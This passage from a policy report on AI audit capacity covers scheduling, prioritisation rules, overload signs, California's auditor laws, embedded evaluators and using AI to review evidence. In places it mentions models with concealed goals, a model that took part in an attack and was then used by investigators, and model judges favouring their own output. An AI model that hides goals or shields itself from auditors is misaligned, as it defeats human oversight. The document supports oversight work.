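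Moving work away from the peak may be the most useful step. In Korea, doing more of an audit before year-end reduced the damage from the busy season, but firms did no more early work on busy-season audits than on others. An AI audit body could review governance records, interview staff and prepare its tests before a release date is known. The Illinois audit requirement can begin for several developers on the same day, January 1, 2028, so a body that audits several of them should try to agree on different months for their audits to avoid creating its own busy season.

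### Choosing what to check first

Some peaks in workload will remain after a manager has rescheduled everything that can move. The body needs rules for what to check first, and it should write them before the peak, when nobody knows which developer they will favor. It can test each rule by imagining a developer that times its releases for busy periods to get lighter scrutiny. A company that rushes to match a rival's launch would get the same lighter scrutiny by accident.

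Suppose all five developers release a model in the same four weeks. The body now has 20 assessors, which gives it about 262 person-days. Five full checks would take 300, and an incident could take another 40. With no annual audits in that period, the body could divide its time as follows.

| Use of time | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Reserve for one incident | 40 |
| Minimum check of all five releases, 20 days each | 100 |
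| Extending the check to full depth for the two riskiest releases | 80 |
| Extending it for one of the other three, drawn by lot | 40 |
| Unassigned | 2 |
| **Total** | **262** |

**Risk-based order** puts the most dangerous releases first. The ranking should depend on how much harm the model could do and how much has changed since the last check, and should favor releases where a finding could still affect the launch. Developers could easily exploit this rule on its own by launching a moderately risky model in the same week as a rival's most powerful one, expecting to be audited last, or by describing a major change as a small update. The audit body should therefore do the ranking itself and move a developer up if its previous release got only a short check.

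**A minimum audit depth for every developer** ensures that none escapes scrutiny completely. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to make the lowest assurance level a baseline for all frontier AI applies the same idea to whole audits. However, a minimum also shows a developer how little scrutiny it might face. If the 20 days always go to the same tests, the developer can prepare for those and neglect the rest, so the body should keep part of the minimum check unpredictable.

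**Random checks** give developers less reason to release during crowded periods. In the example, each of the three lower-ranked releases has a one-in-three chance of a full check. A developer that timed all four of its yearly releases for crowded periods, and never ranked among the two riskiest, would have only about a 20% chance of avoiding a full check every time. Ibanez and Toffel note that some inspection agencies go first to the places they suspect are worst, others to those they have left longest, and others choose at random. An AI body can combine all three methods.

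The two releases that got only the minimum should stay on the schedule. The body could finish both audits in a quieter period, perhaps within 90 days of launch, which would take 80 person-days. A developer could then delay full scrutiny but not avoid it. It would still launch its model after a lighter check, and no rule for dividing the body's time can prevent that unless someone has the power to delay the launch.

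**Reserved time for incidents** is the first thing a busy manager will want to use for other work. If five incidents a year arrived at random, two or more would fall in the same four-week period only about 8% of the time. A reserve of 40 person-days per period, enough for one incident, would therefore usually be sufficient. That adds up to 440 person-days a year. The body would expect to use 200 of them, and the other 240 would come out of the slack that the 20 assessors provide. Once it's too late in a period for an incident to need the reserved days, the body can use them for unfinished checks. Real incidents cluster more than this calculation assumes, as they did in July 2026.

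A developer could also benefit from a crowded period if the body moves staff from investigating an incident to assessing releases. The developer under investigation might even be the one with a new release. Different assessors should handle incidents and releases, and a senior manager should have to approve any use of the reserve for other work and record the reason.

**Writing down what was not examined** takes the least effort of the five rules. For each release, the body should list the tests it skipped, the claims it accepted without testing, and whether the cause was time, access or missing skills. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when the important assumptions no longer hold. A short check could have an expiry date for the same reason.

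The statement creates a record, though it won't stop a developer from choosing a crowded week. If the same company's releases repeatedly come in busy periods and get only the minimum audit, a regulator can ask why. Some details may have to stay private, because a public list of untested weaknesses could help an attacker or a developer with something to hide, but the regulator should still get the full list.

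### How an outsider can recognize overload

Regulators, journalists and donors rarely see a body's schedule, but they can ask for a few figures. Each can mislead on its own.

| Sign | What to ask for | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Person-days of accepted work not yet started | A body can keep this low by skipping or shortening checks |
| Hours per audit | Hours by type of job, compared with the previous year | Better software or reusable tests |
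| Senior time | Share of hours from experienced assessors | Several new hires in training |
| Vacancies | Empty posts by skill, and how long each has been empty | A recent increase in the number of posts |
| Missed dates | Share of reports that came after the decision they were meant to inform | Late access from the developer |
| Untested claims | Share of the developer's claims accepted without testing | A broader audit that lists more minor claims |

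Backlog, time per audit and the share of untested claims are more informative together than any one of them is alone. Suppose a body reports no backlog two years in a row, but its average release check falls from 60 person-days to 40 and the share of untested claims rises from 30% to 55%. Unless it has found a much faster way to test, it has probably kept up by checking less. A body with a growing backlog and steady hours per audit may also be short of people, but its finished reports are as reliable as before.

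Gaps in documentation are another sign of overload for anyone who can see the working files. When Persellin and colleagues asked auditors what suffers most as hours increase, 49% put documentation among their top three answers, more than chose professional skepticism or the amount of evidence.

Asking whether staff are happy is less useful. Accounting firms that overworked their employees were less likely to produce high-quality audits even when those employees were satisfied with their careers, according to research by accounting professor Joshua Khavis (described in Manne, 2021).

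### The US audit metrics that never took effect

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), came close to making figures like these public. It had studied the idea since at least 2013, and in 2015 it narrowed 70 possible indicators of audit quality to 28, including workload and staff turnover. It adopted final rules, *Firm and Engagement Metrics*, on November 21, 2024.

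The rules would have covered firms that audit at least one of the larger US public companies. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Adopts Auditor Performance Metrics, Increased Firm Reporting Rules* lists eight areas, down from eleven in the original proposal: partner and manager involvement, workload, training hours, audit experience, industry experience, staff retention, the allocation of audit hours, and restatement history. Firms would have reported some figures for the whole firm and others for each audit. TXCPA's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (2025) explains that the allocation of hours meant the share worked before and after the client's year-end. Readers could have used it to see how much work a firm left for the busy season.

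The rules needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB withdrew them on February 11, 2025, before the SEC had approved them, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Sibayan (2025), in *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics*, cites a Bloomberg Law report that the PCAOB wanted to be sure the SEC under the new Trump administration would support any final version. The PCAOB indicated that it would do more work on the rules, but Ho (2025), in *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, thought it unclear whether a revised version would follow in the next four years.

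Audit firms had strongly opposed the rules. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents them, told the SEC that the PCAOB had not done enough economic analysis or followed due process, and that approval would not be in the public interest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that audit committee members neither wanted nor needed the metrics, and that the PCAOB had conceded they were unlikely to help ordinary investors make decisions. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) reports that the accountants' professional body warned the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies.

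Persellin and colleagues note that in 2014 the Center for Audit Quality had recommended that auditors tell audit committees about workloads above 40 hours a week, so the Center did not object to measuring workload itself. The dispute was largely about whether everyone else should see such figures, in what form and at what cost.

The argument about audit committees is the weakest of these objections when applied to AI oversight, because a company director can ask the auditor for staffing figures in private, while a legislator or member of the public who relies on an AI audit usually can't. The concern about ordinary investors is stronger, because a number such as "18% senior time" means little without something to compare it with. Regulators and researchers could make that comparison if several bodies counted hours the same way.

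The reporting burden on small organizations is a serious problem in this field, and reporting on all eight areas for every job could take assessors away from their assessments. A small evaluator could instead publish the six figures in the table once a year. It already needs most of them for its own planning, and delaying publication by several months would avoid revealing a developer's release plans.

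The PCAOB's list included senior involvement, workload and retention. For AI oversight, it would also need measures of backlog, missed launch decisions and claims accepted without testing.

Experience in South Korea shows that public reporting of audit hours is practical. The accounting firm PwC disclosed that 110 auditors worked 43,411 hours, or about 5,400 eight-hour days, on its 2014 audit of Samsung Electronics. That is more than twice what the hypothetical body needs in a year to oversee all five of its developers.

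## Adding capacity from outside the body

PwC could staff the Samsung audit because it is a large firm that moves staff between projects. A body with twelve assessors has to find extra help elsewhere. It can hire private auditors, place assessors inside the developers, use AI to read evidence, let developers do some of the checking, or share the work with other governments.

The number of person-days in a contract overstates the capacity the body gains. For example, if a private firm supplies 100 person-days for an audit, and the body's own staff spend 10 briefing the firm and 15 checking its work, the body gains only 75.

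### California's two auditor laws

California is trying to build a supply of private auditors with recognized qualifications. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may audit AI companies. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or carry out such an audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

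The conflict rules leave a fairly large pool of candidates. An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. Someone who worked there on something else may be eligible sooner, unless another tie would impair their objectivity. An earlier draft would have barred individual auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

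Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because they already have their own regulator. The exemption could bring large accounting firms into the market quickly, though they would still need specialists to test for dangerous capabilities.

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

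The agency must also consider whether an applicant employs "or otherwise engag[es]" people with enough technical expertise. An IVO can therefore rely on experts it doesn't employ, and three applicants could name the same biologist. To avoid counting that person's time more than once, the agency should ask how many days each expert has promised to each applicant.

The laws gave the agency until January 2028 to publish the IVO criteria and until January 2029 to open the registry. Newsom moved these deadlines up to May 1 and December 1, 2027, in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The registry should now open a month before the first Illinois audits can begin, and the same firms will probably want to work in both states.

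Neither law trains or hires assessors, and running the system will take money and expert time. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). At the assumed $2,000 per person-day, the same money would buy 2,500 to 5,000 person-days of auditing. SB 813 also requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the people the state hopes will meet the criteria will have to spend time writing them.

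Developers have less reason to hire an IVO than they would have had under the bill's first version. That version would have given a company with a certified model a presumption of reasonable care at the start of any lawsuit over injury or property damage, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives an accounting firm no assurance that, if it trains 50 people in AI auditing, anyone will hire them.

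### What the state proposed in November

A legal requirement would make demand for audits more certain. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the Government Operations Agency prepared with help from four outside experts. Its recommendations would make the voluntary system mandatory for large frontier developers.

| Question | Law as enacted | Proposal of November 2026 |
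|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an independent check? | No | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment |
| Who may do it? | Registered auditors, for compliance audits from 2029; IVO status is optional | IVOs with a state license, which the state could revoke |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | The developer may | Left to legislators, with a surcharge on audit fees |
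| Who gets the findings? | The developer | State regulators too, without redactions |

The proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly to put independent verification into law, starting in January, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions.

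*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out a requirement for checks throughout training, development and deployment, which would create far more work than one compliance audit a year. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, supports a recommendation to count a company as a large frontier developer if it invests enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would cover companies that train powerful models before they sell much, but it would also increase the number of companies to oversee. AVERI wants IVOs to watch first for steps toward recursive self-improvement, which would at least give short-staffed auditors a place to start.

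Licensing would let the state remove an incompetent or compromised auditor. The threat of removal is weaker if only a few auditors hold licenses, since removing one could leave several developers without an auditor. The state would need to know in advance which other auditors had the skills and time to take over.

Having officials assign auditors could also help with scheduling. A state office that knew every developer's audit dates could reschedule audits that overlap, or send the only available biologist to the riskier model. It would need an up-to-date record of each auditor's skills, conflicts of interest and free weeks, and staff to maintain it. The report asks the state only to consider state assignment, according to CalMatters. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays auditors.

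The surcharge would pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a $1 million audit would raise $50,000, or the cost of 25 person-days. Independent researchers could benefit from the computers, but the money would not pay for more auditors.

### Whether auditors would compete on speed

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants governments to set the safety outcomes that developers must achieve and license private organizations to verify them. Several of these organizations would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and any that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its license. Gillian Hadfield, an expert who advised on California's November report, proposed a similar system in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

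This plan is attractive to a government that can't match private salaries, because the government needs only enough expertise to write standards and supervise the verifiers. Private firms recruit the larger number of people who run the tests, and they can raise their fees when demand grows, which a public agency with a fixed budget can't do.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks competition would have the opposite effect. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he argues that a developer that chooses its own verifier will want one that is quick, cheap and undemanding, so verifiers that want its business will do the minimum the government requires. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that rated packages of risky loans as very safe before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a competitor if an agency refused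 to give the one they wanted. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, whereas any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away.

Scholl adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000. California could end up in the same position if two or three IVOs dominate the market.

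A regulator could mistake this kind of competition for extra capacity, since an IVO that halves the length of its release checks can do twice as many without hiring anyone. A license should therefore require IVOs to report how many hours they spend on each audit and what share of claims they leave untested.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that Fathom relies on to improve testing. The state could probably preserve that competition by giving more assignments to verifiers that find problems others miss, or that do well when officials plant a known flaw in a test model. The state, rather than the developer, would then judge the verifiers' work. Officials would need considerable expertise to do this well, and a state with such experts could use them to do audits instead.

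### Who pays, and who controls access

Developers are the easiest source of money because they have plenty of it and can spend it without a vote in a legislature. They could pay for more assessors within months. How much this funding weakens the body's independence depends heavily on whether the developer can also end the contract.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that would hire evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With such a fund, evaluators could criticize a company without losing its fee. The fund could also sign multiyear contracts, which would help smaller evaluators promise salaries to recruits.

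A common fund still needs rules about who controls it. If five developers contribute equally and appoint most of its managers, an evaluator has an incentive to please all five. Contributions should be compulsory and follow a fixed formula, so that a company can't withhold money after a bad report.

With public funding, developers do not pay assessors at all, but the number of assessors depends on a government's budget and politics. A mandatory fee that developers pay to the government would make funding somewhat more predictable, provided legislators could not spend the money on something else.

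Under all of these arrangements, evaluators would still need to stay on good terms with developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with them. An evaluator with a secure income still has nothing to test if a company stops sharing its models, so pooled funding would work much better alongside a legal right to test.

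Making audits compulsory also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. A law that specifies access, hours or repeated tests leaves less room for minimal compliance than one that requires only "an audit."

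### Assessors inside the developer

Embedded evaluators need less time to get started because they already have accounts, laptops and confidentiality agreements when a new model arrives, and they know whom to ask about it. If an outside team spends 10 of the 60 person-days for each release check on such preparations, the hypothetical body spends 40 person-days on them per developer each year, or 200 across all five, which is more than the 165 that one assessor provides. Embedded assessors could save most of that time.

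Someone who is in the building every week can follow the company's live internal systems as they change and observe things a visiting team never sees, such as a dispute over whether to postpone a test.

The drawback is that an embedded assessor can't easily help anyone else. The hypothetical body's only biologist can test 11 releases a year across the five developers. Embedded in one developer, the same person would test four releases in 60 days and spend the other 105 days on whatever else that company needs. Seven releases at the other developers would lose their biological tests.

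Embedding also uses up a small staff quickly. Placing two people at each of five developers would take ten of the body's twelve assessors. The remaining two would have to cover for sickness and resignations, and respond to any incident that needed a separate team.

The six METR employees at Anthropic bring experience of frontier evaluations, while Accenture, which is supplying Anthropic with embedded evaluators through its AI business Faculty, can probably add people faster and replace those who leave. The two groups could check each other's work by separately examining some of the same questions.

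METR's visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack covered only one incident. The companies' pledges to use outside auditors add little capacity until a contract specifies how many assessors will come, for how many months, and what they can access. The contract should also specify who can remove an assessor, since "embedded" overstates an evaluator's access if the developer can remove them at any time.

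California may make embedding compulsory. In an executive order, Newsom asked for advice on placing IVOs inside all large frontier developers, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says mandatory embedded evaluators are among the November report's recommendations. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have gone further in an open letter, suggesting that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. If five developers each hosted two groups of six, they would need 60 assessors, compared with the 25 technical staff METR listed in November.

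A smaller version would embed one or two generalists at each developer and send specialists when needed. The generalists would keep the files current, arrange access and notice changes, so that a biologist or security expert could start work on the first day of a visit. This would still save most of the start-up time without tying the scarcest specialists to one company, although the developer would have to clear visiting specialists in advance.

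### Using AI to read the evidence

AI can help an assessor cover more without hiring. It saves the most time in searching logs, sorting documents by subject, comparing versions of a policy, drafting test questions and running standard tests. It helps much less with steps that depend on other people, such as negotiating access, interviewing a worried employee or getting a developer to answer a question.

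The savings are therefore smaller than AI's reading speed implies. In the hypothetical annual audit of 200 person-days, documents and tests take 100. If AI cut those to 50 but checking its work took 15, the audit would still need 165. The body would save about a sixth of its time, which is useful but not enough to move to a much deeper level of assurance.

The amount of human checking needed depends on what the AI might have missed. If an AI system searches 10,000 transcripts for attempts to deceive people and flags 200, assessors can read all 200 and throw out the false alarms. At half an hour each, this takes 12.5 person-days.

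The other 9,800 transcripts are harder to check because nobody has read them. Assessors could read a random sample of 300, which would take almost 19 person-days. If they find none that the AI should have flagged, they can be 95% confident that it should have flagged fewer than about 1% of the 9,800. (When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But 1% of 9,800 is 98 transcripts, and a single one might contain the evidence that matters most. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 and about 188 person-days, more days than one assessor works in a year.

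Assessors can estimate how often the AI misses something with less work by planting known cases. An assessor could mix 50 transcripts that contain deception in with the others and count how many the AI flags. If it flags 45, its miss rate on those cases is 10%. The rate for real cases could be higher, because people tend to plant examples they already know how to recognize. The two methods work best together, with some planted cases copied from past incidents and some written by a colleague who doesn't know how the search works.

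Human assessors should also read the original evidence behind every important finding. A summary can leave out a sentence that changes what the evidence means, and a second AI asked to check the first may make the same mistake. Assessors need to read some evidence on both sides of each conclusion, including records that the AI judged irrelevant. They should also make the final judgment about how serious a problem is, since somebody has to defend that judgment to the developer.

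Published studies of AI graders and auditors show useful but uneven performance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. However, the order of the answers could change its choice, and it tended to choose longer ones. An auditor can reduce the first problem by running each comparison in both orders.

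Finding a hidden flaw is harder and closer to what an audit involves. In 2025, Anthropic gave an AI agent a model that researchers had trained to have a concealed goal. The agent identified the root of the problem in 13% of its attempts. When another system combined the results of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. This is a good reason to run several investigations instead of one.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better, so the studies' error rates shouldn't be used in a plan for 2027. The errors in METR's AI-written analysis of the Hugging Face attack suggest that checking is still necessary, but that was a single, hurried investigation. An audit body can get a more relevant figure by recording how often its assessors had to correct the AI on each type of task.

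### When the audited company supplies the AI

When an auditor uses a developer's own model to examine that developer, the model may conceal something or share the weakness the auditor is looking for, and better accuracy won't solve this problem. METR's investigators faced an extreme case, because the model they used had taken part in the attack.

A model may also have a more ordinary bias toward its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to rate their own text more highly than human raters did. The tendency was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing. The study covered summaries of news articles, so it doesn't show that a model will excuse its own dangerous behavior, but it gives auditors a reason not to use a model as the only judge of its own output.

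The developer also controls the service. It can change the model during the audit, limit how fast the auditor can use it, or charge more than the auditor can pay. Free access helps an auditor with little money, but it makes the audit depend on a gift from the company being audited. If the developer can read the auditor's prompts, it may learn before any interviews which departments or releases the auditor suspects.

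Using a competitor's model avoids some of these problems, but a developer won't want its internal records on a rival's computers. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on hardware it controls. Open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, and the auditor would have to pay for the computers and the people who maintain them. A public computing service such as CalCompute could meet part of that need if California opened it to auditors and made it secure enough for confidential material.

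A practical compromise is to use the developer's model for the first search and an independently run model to repeat part of it. The auditor should give both models the same planted cases and have humans read the transcripts on which they disagree. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it may seem, since companies train their models on similar text and sometimes on one another's output. The contract should keep the model version fixed, prevent the developer from reading the prompts and let the auditor keep its own records.

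### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

A short-staffed body can also ask the developer to do some of the checking. Aviation illustrates both the appeal and the risks of this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers set up units of company employees who certify designs on the agency's behalf.

The practical case for the system is strong. Company engineers know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that bringing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Air travel also became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated much of its certification work, so delegation doesn't inevitably lead to disaster.

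Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. At the time, Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification. It found that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of the work, and that its office had too little experience with important technical aspects of the aircraft. Separate groups at the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have examined the system's unusual use of the aircraft's tail more closely if they had understood the whole system.

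The panel recommended that the FAA review the office's staffing so that a lack of experienced engineers would not limit its decisions about which checks to keep in-house. Such a shortage can make an agency dependent on those it delegates to. The agency first delegates routine work to free its staff for more important work. Later it delegates harder work because nobody is free, and after some years its remaining staff may no longer know enough to take that work back.

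In 2015 the US Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA lacked an effective way to calculate how many people it needed to oversee delegated work. The FAA could count its inspectors and the company's representatives, but those numbers didn't show whether supervision was adequate.

Understaffing was only part of the failure. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had concealed important information from its customers, pilots and the FAA. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. A larger FAA office might have asked better questions, but the findings don't prove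 that it would have prevented the crashes.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of a company's unit and created penalties for company managers who interfere with the members' work. Company employees still certify aircraft, so Congress evidently thought delegation was worth keeping under closer supervision.

### What to leave with an AI developer

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, already relies on AI developers for much of the initial work. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have a role in verifying their claims, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain. Outsiders would waste a lot of time rebuilding every test from scratch.

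A developer can reasonably run routine tests, collect logs and draft the safety case, but it should have less say over which tests count as routine. The overseer should choose which results to check after the developer has submitted them, so that the developer's staff can't prepare the selected ones more carefully.

Repeating a few tests saves time but catches fewer problems than people may expect. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results and four of them are seriously wrong. An assessor who repeats four tests at random has only a 36% chance of picking at least one of the wrong results. Repeating ten raises the chance to 70%. If each test takes two person-days, repeating ten takes 20 person-days instead of 80 for all 40. The overseer should always repeat the tests for the most dangerous capabilities rather than leave them to a random draw.

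Employees who do delegated work also need a way to reach the overseer without going through their managers. The Boeing survey is relevant here because OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers warned that their colleagues were frightened. An audit body could interview a few of these employees privately each year and ask whether anyone had pressed them to change a result. Five half-day interviews, each with two assessors, would take only five person-days.

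An overseer should set a minimum number of checks it will always do itself, and keep enough staff to take back a delegated task within a fixed period. If it can't take back biological tests, for example, it should report that it depends on the developer for them. When an overseer delegates more because its assessors have left, it should record that as a loss of supervisory capacity, even if the number of completed checks stays the same.

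### Sharing tests between governments

A government can also get help from another government that has already done the work. In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Such cooperation can combine different specialties, and a developer has to set up access and answer questions for fewer separate teams.

In a hypothetical case, two governments each spend 60 person-days checking the same release, for a total of 120. A joint check might take 80, including time to coordinate and to examine matters that interest only one government. The 40 person-days saved could go to a release that neither government would otherwise have had time to check.

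Governments also lose some independence when they share a result. If a single test has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, two tests with independent errors have an 84% chance of finding it between them. If both governments rely on one test, the chance stays at 60%. The governments can recover some of the difference by sharing the setup and raw data but analyzing the results separately. For the most serious risks, two full tests may be worth the extra time.

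Medical device regulation offers a working model for joint audits. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States let device makers undergo a single quality-system audit that covers all five countries' requirements. The regulators first had to agree on what the auditor would examine and which auditors to trust, and AI regulators would have to do the same.

California's SB 813 makes a modest start by directing the state to let auditors reuse earlier assessments that meet the state's requirements. Mondaq cautions that reuse is not automatic, because someone must compare the old audit with the new rules and fill any gaps. That comparison could take a few days, while a new audit would take months.

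Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that medium-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic influence on the largest AI companies. O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one. Smaller agreements may come first, since two institutes that trust each other can share a test without a treaty.

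Sharing results could be especially useful when a developer gives access to some overseers but not others. With Mythos 5.1, an agreement to exchange results with American testers could have given British officials at least some findings. The American testers' confidentiality terms would have had to allow it, so governments should negotiate permission to share before they accept a model.
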